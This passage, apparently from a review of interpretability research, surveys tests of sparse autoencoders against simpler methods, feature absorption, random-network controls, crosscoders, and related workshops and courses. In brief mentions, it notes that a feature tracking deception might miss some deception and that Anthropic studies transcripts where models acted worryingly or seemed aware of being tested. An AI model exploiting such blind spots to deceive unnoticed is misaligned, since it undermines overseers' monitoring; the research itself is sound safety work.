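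Whether this counts as academic uptake depends on whether one goes by venue or by the researchers' affiliations and funding. The first refereed paper on the list appeared at an academic venue, but its authors listed their affiliations as EleutherAI, a non-profit research group; MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers; the Bristol AI Safety Centre; and Apollo Research, where Sharkey had moved from Conjecture. Their funding came largely from organisations concerned with AI risk. By August 2024 Hoagy Cunningham was a co-author of one of Anthropic's research updates. Of the four conference papers in the table, only *Sparse Feature Circuits* came mainly from universities (Northeastern, MIT and the Technion), though one of its authors was independent.

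The two lab papers started from Anthropic's post, although by 2024 researchers also had a refereed source, the ICLR paper, for a very similar method. Rajamanoharan and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both used the 2023 Anthropic autoencoder, with separate encoder and decoder directions, as the baseline they tried to improve on. The DeepMind paper also recommends the post as a fuller introduction to training autoencoders on language models.

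## Sparse autoencoders tested against simpler methods

The new designs of 2024 reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active features. This didn't show whether autoencoders were worth training when a simpler method might do the same job, or whether the network itself used their features. From September 2024, a series of papers examined both questions. Many used Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders for the open Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind had released the collection in August 2024, so university groups could test strong autoencoders without training their own.

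### Steering and detecting known concepts

To steer a model with an autoencoder, one picks a feature, such as the one labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", and adds its direction to the activations, so that the model mentions the bridge whatever the question. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared this with other ways of getting the same result. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, and assembled 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained it. The competing methods included:

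- prompting, in which another language model writes an instruction to bring in the concept
- LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices
- difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it, and uses the result as a direction
- ReFT-r1, the team's own method, which learns one direction for both detection and steering

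A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0, so a model can't score well by only repeating a word for the concept, such as "bridge".

For detection, Wu and colleagues measured the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the four layers.

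| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | |

The benchmark took its concepts from the automatically written labels of Gemma Scope features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. Many of those labels must have been poor, because using the training examples instead to choose each feature closed most of the gap in detection. But the improved score was about the same as that of a classifier that only counts words, and choosing features this way didn't improve steering. The linear probe, one of the best detectors, steered even worse than the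 autoencoder, so performance on one task is evidently a poor predictor of performance on the other.

More than a year later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that bad labels had made autoencoders look worse than they are. They relabelled features with users' tags for posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A feature that fires often on posts tagged "baseball" and rarely on others gets the label "baseball". After filtering out features with little influence on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches. On several of the sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though below prompting. Leaving out the filter made only a modest difference, which is good evidence that features chosen for what they respond to also tend to have the matching effect on the output.

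The comparison with LoRA is less secure. LoRA was scored on AxBench's original concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen scored autoencoders on the concepts that suited the autoencoders best. The simpler labels also raised prompting's score, so LoRA might do better with them too. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, and think it is more useful for checking what a feature represents than for controlling a model in practice.

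### Probes with scarce, noisy or shifted data

Sparse autoencoders should help most when a probe has little good data to learn from. With only twenty examples, a probe can find many accidental patterns in the thousands of dimensions of a raw activation. A short list of meaningful features should contain fewer. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations.

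With many autoencoders to choose from, one will beat the baselines on any given test by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used validation data to pick the best of all the available probes before looking at the test data. They compared the test results with and without autoencoder probes among the candidates.

With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Autoencoders gave no meaningful improvement with 2 to 1,024 training examples, or when one class made up as little as 5% of the examples. The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels. This made validation data unreliable, so they compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression and found that the autoencoder probe did no better.

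On eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data, the autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it didn't fire on the French phrase.

The same paper re-examined a result from the Transformer Circuits Thread. In October 2024 Anthropic had reported that classifiers built on autoencoder features slightly outperformed ones built on raw activations. Anthropic used a single dataset and took each feature's maximum over all the tokens in a prompt. This makes sense for a feature, which may fire on only one word, but Anthropic did the same for each dimension of the raw activations, and a single dimension usually has no meaning of its own. Kantamneni and colleagues found that autoencoder classifiers won on 2.2% of datasets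 when every method used only the last token, and on 19.6% when the autoencoder classifiers could use the whole prompt. The figure fell to 8.7% once the baselines also had a sensible way to use the whole prompt, which showed that much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

Autoencoders also seemed to reveal errors in the data. One feature fired on sentences that a well-known grammar dataset labels as correct, but many of them were ungrammatical. Logistic regression led to the same discovery, but on the mislabelled sentences the single feature was considerably more accurate than either logistic regression or a probe with 128 features, probably because it had less freedom to learn the wrong labels. This small, accidental success suggests that a feature found without labels can be useful when the labels are bad.

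### Whether the usual scores predict usefulness

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tested whether better reconstruction, the aim of most new designs, also improves performance on other measures. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. For one measure, they copied some features from "Tokyo" to "Paris" inside a model and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as the city's language.

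Better reconstruction did not reliably improve results on the benchmark's other measures. The clearest example was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, so that broad features must reconstruct activations without the narrow ones. It was somewhat worse at reconstruction but best on five of the eight measures within the usual range of sparsity. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better and had features that were easier to describe, but most designs became worse at separating concepts as they grew. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat autoencoders on several of the benchmark's tasks.

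The benchmark is a doubtful guide to further progress. Chanin (2026), who helped build it, audited six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Chanin scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. On one measure of how well an autoencoder separates related concepts, the average was 0.094 and the standard deviation was 0.021. Two autoencoders' scores would have to differ by 0.083, nearly as large as the average score itself, before anyone could tell them apart from one run of each. At some settings, scores on this measure and a related one fell during training, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. Chanin recommends dropping both measures.

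The remaining measures could distinguish very different designs but not the small variations that researchers usually compare. Chanin trained four versions of the Matryoshka design three times each. Only seven of 34 scores varied more between versions than chance would explain, and four of the seven were measures of reconstruction. Of the measures Chanin tested, the most reliable used the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had collected. Some published improvements may therefore be noise, which would fit the probing study's finding that successive designs from 2023 and 2024 brought no statistically significant gain.

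### Dictionaries of different sizes

An autoencoder could lose to simpler methods on practical tasks and still reveal how a network represents things. Bricken and colleagues had raised the possibility in *Towards Monosemanticity* of an ideal set of features that smaller dictionaries only summarise. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether bigger dictionaries approach a canonical set, defined as one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts.

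"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a technique called stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the small dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the small dictionary already represented the same thing, and the sum now counts it twice. Between dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 features for GPT-2 small, features whose nearest counterpart had a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. The larger dictionary had 657 of these, including one for the phrase "make sure", so small dictionaries miss some things altogether.

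A different problem with bigger dictionaries is that they can merge independent features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six features can represent every combination, but it needs two active features for a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, even though they add no information and hide the fact that colour and shape are independent.

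To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It represented each of the 49,152 directions as a combination of about four simpler ones, drawn from a set of 2,304. The feature for Einstein split into parts including science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The simpler directions also closely resembled those in an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

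The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so this list of parts leaves out much of "Einstein". Prieto and colleagues also found, with the months of the year, that related concepts tend to have similar directions, so an Einstein feature might point partly towards "science" even if the network uses it as a unit. The experiment gives stronger evidence that no single dictionary size is correct than that large dictionaries contain the wrong features. Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

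Paulo and Belrose reported in an ICLR 2026 paper that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, so the data does not determine a unique set of features.

### Feature absorption

A feature can also look as if it has one clear meaning and yet fail to fire where it should. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, traced this to concepts that form a hierarchy. Every time the word "short" appears, so does a word that starts with S. Let *a* be the direction for "starts with S" and *b* the direction for "short", both of length one and at right angles. On the word "short", the activation is *a* + *b*, and an autoencoder can rebuild it exactly in two ways:

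1. It can fire one feature for *a* and one for *b*, each at strength 1. The total strength, which the L1 penalty charges for, is 2.
2. It can learn the direction (*a* + *b*)/√2 for "short" and fire only that, at strength √2, or about 1.41.

The second solution has a lower L1 penalty, so training favours it. The "short" feature has absorbed part of the "starts with S" feature, which now fires on other words that start with S but not on "short". Training still favours the second solution if a limit on the number of active features replaces the L1 penalty, because that solution uses one feature instead of two.

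Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they were independent. But when one feature could occur only together with another, the autoencoder's unit for the broader feature stopped firing whenever the narrower feature was present.

The researchers then found the same pattern in Gemma Scope. One feature in an early layer seemed to detect words that start with S, but it didn't fire on "short". A feature for "short" fired instead. The "short" feature's direction contained only about a fifth as much of "starts with S" as the main feature's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, which made up the difference. Deleting the "short" feature damaged the model's ability to identify the first letter of "short". After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, deleting it had no significant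 effect. This is strong evidence because it shows where the missing information went and that the model uses it.

Absorption occurred in all of the several hundred language-model autoencoders the team tested. It may be one reason autoencoder features make poor probes. It is also a particular problem for safety monitoring, because a feature that seems to track deception might fail to activate on kinds of deception that have their own, more specific feature.

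### Random networks and random dictionaries

If an interpretability method finds equally good features in a network that has learned nothing, its results can't be evidence about learning. When Bricken and colleagues tested a control with shuffled weights, they found little beyond features for single tokens. But in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that the automated scores most later papers rely on do not separate trained transformers from random ones.

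The two findings are compatible. A feature that fires only on the word "the" is easy to describe, and the description predicts its activations well, so an automated score can be high for features that a person would find trivial. The paper was originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the newer title attributes the problem to the metrics.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version they fixed the feature directions at random values and trained the rest. In another they did the same with the encoder, which determines when each feature fires. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, they trained the directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

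The soft-frozen version scored close to the fully trained one: 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing facts such as the country Paris is in. But a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with another direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of the main model tested typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen dictionary could therefore still learn a good deal, and calling it random overstates the result.

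The fully frozen versions are cleaner controls, and their results are more mixed. The share of variance reconstructed fell from 0.85 to about 0.6, and the score for changing facts fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. But in one probing comparison, random directions did as well as learned ones, at 0.70 each. With over 70,000 features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, so a good probing score for the best feature is weak evidence that the autoencoder has found something the network uses.

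Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When all features were equally common, a top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, while three other recent designs recovered almost none but explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the top-k design recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data well while missing most of the true features, and the rare features it misses may be the ones a safety researcher most wants to find. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

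### Crosscoders

The field's response to a later Anthropic post was quicker and more constructive. In October 2024 the company's researchers described crosscoders, autoencoders that learn one dictionary for several sets of activations at once. One use is to compare a base model with the chat model made from it by fine-tuning. Each feature i has a single strength f_i but two directions, one for each model, and training minimises

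|x_base − x'_base|² + |x_chat − x'_chat|² + λ · Σ_i f_i · (|d_i,base| + |d_i,chat|)

Earlier researchers had found features whose directions had almost zero length in the base model and concluded, as seems natural, that fine-tuning had introduced the concepts.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the penalty can make a shared concept look unique to the chat model. Two simple cases illustrate how a penalty of this form can mislead:

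- A concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and λ is 0.2. As in an ordinary autoencoder, the penalty lowers each contribution by λ/2. The chat model's comes out as 0.9 and the base model's as 0, so a weak concept looks like an absent one.
- A concept has strength 1 in both models. A single shared feature costs 2λ. Two separate features, one for each model, also cost 2λ. Training has no reason to prefer the shared feature, and may report one concept as two differences.

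Replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations across a batch of tokens, gave a crosscoder with far fewer false differences. BatchTopK avoids shrinkage, and a shared feature takes up only one of the activations kept, where two separate features would take up two. The new crosscoder still found features specific to the chat model, including ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal, and these affected the model's behaviour as expected.

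The preprint came out in April 2025, six months after Anthropic's post, and the paper appeared at NeurIPS that year. The researchers kept Anthropic's idea, tested the inference people were drawing from it, and fixed the part that failed. The fault was familiar, since shrinkage was partly why DeepMind and OpenAI had already moved away from the plain L1 penalty.

### Who ran the tests

The main refereed tests of ordinary autoencoders appeared within a year and a half of *Towards Monosemanticity*, which came out in October 2023.

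| Work | First version | Lag in months | Lead authors at | Conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues | September 2024 | 11 | LASR Labs and University College London | NeurIPS 2025 |
| Wu and colleagues | January 2025 | 15 | Stanford | ICML 2025 |
| Leask and colleagues | February 2025 | 16 | Durham University and independent | ICLR 2025 |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | February 2025 | 16 | MIT | ICML 2025 |
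| Karvonen and colleagues | March 2025 | 17 | Independent | ICML 2025 |

Universities had a larger part in this work than in developing the method, but some of the critics had worked on the method themselves. Neel Nanda is a co-author of three of the five papers, and Lee Sharkey, whose team had singled out the sparse autoencoder in 2022, is a co-author of the one by Leask and colleagues. They had little to gain from finding that the method did badly, which makes their negative results more credible.

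In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided to reduce its work on sparse autoencoders. The team had designed the gated version and released Gemma Scope, and two of its members had just co-written the probing study. Korznikov and colleagues cite the team's findings, together with AxBench, as evidence that autoencoders underperform in practical applications. The team's decision is weaker evidence than the experiments behind it, because such decisions also depend on what else the researchers could work on.

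### Finding concepts nobody has named

Defenders of autoencoders reply that most of these tests evaluate them on the wrong task. Difference in means requires examples of a concept, so researchers must already have that concept in mind. An autoencoder needs no labels and may find concepts that nobody was looking for. Wu and colleagues concede this limitation of their supervised methods and suggest that the two approaches could complement each other. The title of the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, cited in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), summarizes the defenders' reply.

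Sparse autoencoders have been useful in some studies of protein models. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, and biologists don't have a complete list of the properties such a model might pick up. A feature that tracks an unexpected property can be useful even if a probe trained for that property would detect it more accurately, because the feature led researchers to look for the property.

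The reply is plausible, and benchmarks with concepts fixed in advance can't refute it, but it doesn't answer all the criticism. Searching for unknown concepts depends on the features being real and their descriptions being accurate, and absorption and the random controls cast doubt on both. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that simple baselines could make some of the same discoveries. When they ran a logistic regression classifier over a large body of text, for instance, they found that it distinguished human from AI writing partly by punctuation, as an autoencoder feature had already suggested. They still see an advantage in autoencoders, which can separate several influences where a baseline classifier yields one broad direction.

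Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders for this kind of exploration, and in its June 2026 update it called them a valuable tool for characterising safety-relevant behaviour in its models. Its researchers usually start from a transcript in which a model did something worrying and look at which features were active, such as those for distress or awareness of being tested. Anthropic reports that this is difficult in practice because even a short transcript produces thousands of feature activations or more, and many of the features concern syntax or particular words.

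As a partial remedy, researchers in Anthropic's Fellows programme averaged the activations over a whole turn of conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages. In one test, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary autoencoder's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the new one's strongest feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. When a Claude model compared the two sets of features as complete descriptions of a turn, it chose the averaged ones 77% of the time. But the averaged features picked out the right turn from ten 74% of the time, against 95% for the ordinary ones, because averaging loses the specific words. Both sets of features came from autoencoders, so these figures don't show whether either is more useful than having a language model read the transcript.

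## Workshops on mechanistic interpretability

The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop took place at ICML in Vienna on 27 July 2024. ICLR and NeurIPS had already published papers on induction heads and sparse autoencoders, so these ideas first reached refereed venues without the workshop. It may have affected how quickly later papers reached those venues and who paid attention to them.

### The 2024 call for papers

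Seven people organised the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. Five were at universities (Oxford, Tel Aviv, MIT and UC Berkeley), Neel Nanda was at Google DeepMind, and Atticus Geiger was at the small research group Pr(Ai)²R. None were from Anthropic, though Anthropic's Chris Olah gave one of the three invited talks remotely. Kayo Yin, one of the Berkeley students among the organisers, later compared induction heads with function-vector heads.

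The organisers wanted to bring together researchers from industry and academia who, they wrote, "each use their own (slightly different) notation and terminology". Their call for papers cited Anthropic's posts and refereed work in the same brackets and format, so a newcomer couldn't have told from the citations which works had passed peer review. They cited the induction heads post and the ICLR study by Wang and colleagues as examples of working out how language models implement a behaviour. For superposition, they cited two Anthropic posts and the journal paper by Gurnee and colleagues.

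"Decoding superposition" was one of six suggested topics. The organisers called superposition a hypothesis there, but elsewhere they wrote that networks seem to use it, and they encouraged people to build on the "recent successes" of sparse autoencoders. They also listed among the field's open mysteries whether models use superposition at all, and asked whether features and circuits are the right way to think about models. Researchers could therefore submit papers that assumed superposition or tested it.

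They also invited negative results and asked where interpretability beats simpler methods, such as linear probes and fine-tuning, in a fair comparison. Wu et al. and Kantamneni et al. made such comparisons in their ICML 2025 papers, and autoencoders mostly did worse.

The organisers also welcomed "distillations of key and poorly explained concepts" and gave Anthropic's first paper, the 2021 framework for transformer circuits, as their example. They may have meant that the paper's ideas needed a clearer explanation, or that it was itself a good distillation. The second reading is slightly more likely, because the other examples in the sentence, such as a set of coding tutorials, are all things the organisers wanted more of.

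### How the workshop chose papers

Reviewing was double-blind. Papers could be four or eight pages long, plus appendices that reviewers didn't have to read. The organisers allowed 25 days between the submission deadline and their decisions, whereas ICLR takes about four months.

The workshop's organisers accepted 93 papers. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) later reported more than 140 submissions, which makes the acceptance rate at most about two thirds, compared with about a quarter for the NeurIPS main track. The workshop was therefore much less selective, although reviewers still rejected a substantial number of papers.

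The workshop was non-archival. Authors could submit work under review elsewhere, but not work that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted.

### From the first prize to an ICLR talk

The first prize went to *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), by Park, Choe and colleagues. They asked how a model represents the fact that a mammal is a kind of animal. Park and colleagues took each token's vector from the model's output matrix and first "whitened" these vectors, a rescaling that makes them vary equally in all directions. They then estimated a vector ℓ for each concept and argued that

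ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

They argued that what distinguishes mammals from animals in general lies at right angles to the direction for "animal", and that parallel categories, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form the corners of a simplex, which for four categories is a tetrahedron. They tested this on Google's Gemma model with 957 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

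Park and colleagues posted the preprint on 3 June 2024, five days after the workshop's deadline, and a revised version on 9 October. The paper appeared at ICLR 2025, where they gave one of the talks reserved for the top 1.8% of submissions. For ICLR, they added tests on Meta's LLaMA-3 and rewrote the abstract. The new abstract starts from single features such as "is an animal" (the workshop abstract didn't use the term "feature") and describes categories as polytopes (shapes with flat sides) rather than simplices. Some of these changes may have come from comments at the workshop, from the ICLR referees or from the researchers' own plans.

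It remained unsettled after the prize and the talk whether the evidence supports the theory. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a web post, applies the same analysis to categories that should not have this structure. Words for joy were roughly at right angles to words for sadness, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. Categories of random, unrelated objects also formed simplices, and so did animal categories when random numbers replaced the model's token vectors.

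The post's explanation is that whitening pushes token vectors towards right angles whatever the tokens mean. Suppose that tokens a, b and c have vectors of length one at right angles, and that someone invents a category for them with the average vector (a + b + c)/3. The dot product of this vector with a is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself. Therefore

((a + b + c)/3) · (a − (a + b + c)/3) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

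and the supposed sign of a hierarchy appears in a meaningless category. (The post adds the vectors instead of averaging them, in which case this product isn't zero, but the averaged version works.) Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so its vectors can't all be exactly at right angles. But in its 2,048 dimensions even random vectors are so close to right angles that the difference is hard to see on a plot.

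This is a serious objection to the experiments, because a pattern that also appears in random data can't show that the model learned a hierarchy. It doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns what must hold if a model represents concepts in a certain way. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) later found better evidence of hierarchy with a different measurement. The main directions of variation separate branches of WordNet from coarse to fine, in both simple word vectors and language models. The paper attributes this to how often words appear near one another, and concludes that the hierarchy is real but need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions.

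### The board-game test

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* received an honourable mention and appeared at NeurIPS the same year. It trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on each of two models, one that predicts chess moves and one that predicts Othello moves. Each board has a known state, such as a knight on f3, which makes it possible to check directly whether the autoencoders found it. The best autoencoders scored 0.85 out of 1 at reconstructing chess positions, compared with 0.98 for linear probes and 0.01 for autoencoders trained on a model with random weights. The low score for the random model makes this a more demanding test than the automated interpretability scores that Heap and colleagues later criticised.

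The researchers also introduced a training method that gradually makes the sparsity penalty behave more like a count of active features. In the workshop abstract, they reported that it improved results on both existing measures and their own new ones, but in the NeurIPS abstract they claimed an improvement only on the new measure. The narrower claim fits a result in the paper, where gated autoencoders sometimes did better on an older measure.

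NeurIPS closed its submissions on 22 May 2024, a week before the workshop's deadline, so this paper was already under review there and the workshop can't have brought it to NeurIPS any sooner. The workshop did let the researchers present their results in July, before the main conference in December. Adam Karvonen, the first author, was an independent researcher and went on to lead SAEBench, published at ICML 2025.

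### NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2026

The second workshop took place at NeurIPS in San Diego on 7 December 2025. Olah, Been Kim of Google DeepMind and Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce gave the keynotes. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for a third workshop, that more than 600 people attended. ICML accepted the proposal and included the workshop in its July 2026 programme in Seoul (ICML, 2026).

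Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the 2026 programme around a debate between "pragmatic and ambitious approaches". Roughly, pragmatists judge interpretability by whether it helps with a concrete problem, while proponents of the ambitious approach aim to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible. The disagreement was already visible in the 2024 call, which asked for both useful applications and answers to basic questions about features. By 2026 the two sides had much more evidence to argue about, including autoencoders' disappointing results in comparisons with simpler methods.

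The submission rules changed as well. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) welcomed papers under review at NeurIPS, much as the first workshop had welcomed papers under review elsewhere. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), the announcement of the third meeting, also invited papers that the ICML main conference had already accepted. The workshop adds nothing to the formal status of these papers, but it helps them reach specialists at a conference with thousands of other papers.

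### BlackboxNLP and the regional meetings

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had a workshop on the inner workings of language models, BlackboxNLP, long before 2024. It held a panel on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, and its *Call for Papers* (2026) announced the ninth edition, at the EMNLP conference in Budapest. The workshop draws on psychology, linguistics and neuroscience as well as machine learning. It accepts both non-archival papers and archival ones, which can count as formal publications. Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg formally published the Othello result there in December 2023, which Nanda had described in his comment on the superposition post. All three later helped to organise the NeurIPS 2025 workshop.

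BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* for 2025 comprises 28 full papers, 4 papers from a shared task (a competition on a common benchmark) and 26 non-archival abstracts. Anthropic's three ideas appear in the abstracts as follows:

| Idea | Full papers (28) | Shared task (4) | Non-archival (26) | Share of all 58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | 3 | 0 | 2 | 9% |
| Induction heads | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3% |
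| Superposition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

These figures are minimums because an abstract may omit methods that the paper uses. Even so, most of the programme covered other topics, such as how models handle ambiguous sentences or whether they translate internally into a dominant language.

The papers that did use the ideas often applied them to established problems in language processing. One non-archival contribution studied structural priming, the tendency to reuse a sentence structure just encountered. Removing the attention heads most associated with priming also sharply reduced the models' ability to do induction, and the researchers concluded that induction largely drives priming within one language. A full paper on protecting privacy removed autoencoder features linked to personal information, and reported that email leakage fell from 5.15% to zero. Another proposed a benchmark for autoencoders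 and cited its correlation of more than 70% with SAEBench as support. That support looks weaker now that Chanin has found some of SAEBench's measures unreliable.

BlackboxNLP also ran its shared task on an existing benchmark for mechanistic methods. Three teams entered eight methods for finding the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour. For 2026, BlackboxNLP added a special track on whether interpretability results are reproducible and reliable. A common test and organised replication are useful because researchers in the field often choose their own examples and measures.

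The smaller New England Mechanistic Interpretability (NEMI) workshop also grew, from 21 posters in 2024 to 75 in 2025. Six of the 2025 posters had sparse autoencoders in their titles. Yizhou Liu presented the work on superposition and scaling laws there in August 2025, less than four months before its NeurIPS presentation. That year, computer vision researchers started their own workshop, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, at CVPR, the field's main conference. Its organisers, Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues, wrote in their funding proposal on Manifund that they hoped to interest the wider vision community.

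### Faster publication or a meeting of the convinced

There is little evidence that the workshops helped papers reach refereed publication sooner. The board-game paper was already on its way there. Park and colleagues may have improved theirs after the workshop, but Park had done this before. ML Anthology's *Park, Kiho*, a list of the first author's publications, includes an earlier paper that went from a NeurIPS 2023 workshop to ICML 2024. Prize-winning papers are also the most likely to succeed anywhere. A fair estimate would require following all 93 accepted papers, excluding those already under review elsewhere, and comparing the rest with similar papers that were not in the workshop.

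The workshops probably helped more with discussion between groups, though the participants already thought reverse-engineering networks was worthwhile. Many of the same people took part in successive events. Nanda and Geiger, for example, helped organise the first two workshops, and between them sat together on a panel at another workshop, which NeurIPS listed in 2024.

The workshops' organisers and panellists did not all agree about the results. Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote the critical history of the word "mechanistic", was on the 2024 panel, and the NeurIPS programme lists her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe among the 2025 organisers. The 2024 workshop also gave awards to papers that scrutinised the field's methods. Third prize went to a paper on statistical tests of whether circuits explain what researchers claim they do, and an honourable mention went to one on problems with counterfactual experiments.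 Researchers with other starting points had separate workshops at NeurIPS 2025. Theorists had "What Can('t) Transformers Do?", and cognitive scientists had one on interpreting cognition in deep learning models.

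## University courses

University courses teach induction heads, superposition and sparse autoencoders, and many students first meet these ideas in the version on their syllabus. Courses differ a lot in whether they also assign the papers that tested the ideas.

### From post to classroom

Chris Olah described induction heads to a Stanford audience before Anthropic had published anything on them. He gave a guest lecture on 15 November 2021 in CS25, the university's seminar on transformers. The framework paper came out 37 days later and the induction heads post almost four months later, so the course schedule lists older papers on vision models as reading. In a transcript of the lecture, Stanford's *Transformer Circuits, Induction Heads, In-Context Learning*, Olah calls it his first public talk on this work and describes the sudden jump in in-context learning that the March 2022 post would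 report. A listener objected that a model which completes sums after a few examples probably knew arithmetic already, so it was only using the prompt to work out what to do. Olah replied that such cases lie on a spectrum and agreed that the question was partly semantic.

Ordinary courses were slower. Princeton ran a graduate course on large language models in autumn 2022, with a session on in-context learning on 28 September. The session's six papers did not include the induction heads post, which was more than six months old but had been on arXiv for only four days. The instructors listed other research from 2022 and offered students a blog post in place of one difficult paper, so they had no objection to recent work or to the web. They more likely left the post out because most of the session was about few-shot learning, which Anthropic's score for in-context learning doesn't measure.

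The earliest class found to teach the published post on induction heads is Greg Durrett's lecture at the University of Texas at Austin in spring 2023, about a year after the post appeared. Harvard also taught a graduate course on explainable AI that spring, so Austin may not have been first. In the lecture, *Understanding In-Context Learning*, Durrett presents induction heads alongside two rival accounts, one in which transformers carry out linear regression and one based on Bayesian inference. He notes on a slide that such explanations hadn't led to many changes in how people build transformers. Fu and colleagues had used an induction task to design a new architecture, but their preprint had appeared only that winter. The slides use "in-context learning" for both few-shot prompting and Anthropic's loss-based score, without distinguishing the two.

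The other posts appear in courses from autumn 2024. At Boston College, Grigsby taught the framework and superposition papers to mathematicians, as part of a programme at Harvard. At the University of Southern California (USC), Jia (2024) assigned *Scaling Monosemanticity* four months after Anthropic published it.

| Post | Earliest course found | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* | Grigsby, Boston College | September 2024 | 33 months |
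| *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* | Durrett, Austin | Spring 2023 | About 12 months |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* | Grigsby, Boston College | Around 1 October 2024 | About 24 months |
| *Towards Monosemanticity* | Grigsby, reading list only | Autumn 2024 | About 11 months |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Jia, USC | 25 September 2024 | 4 months |

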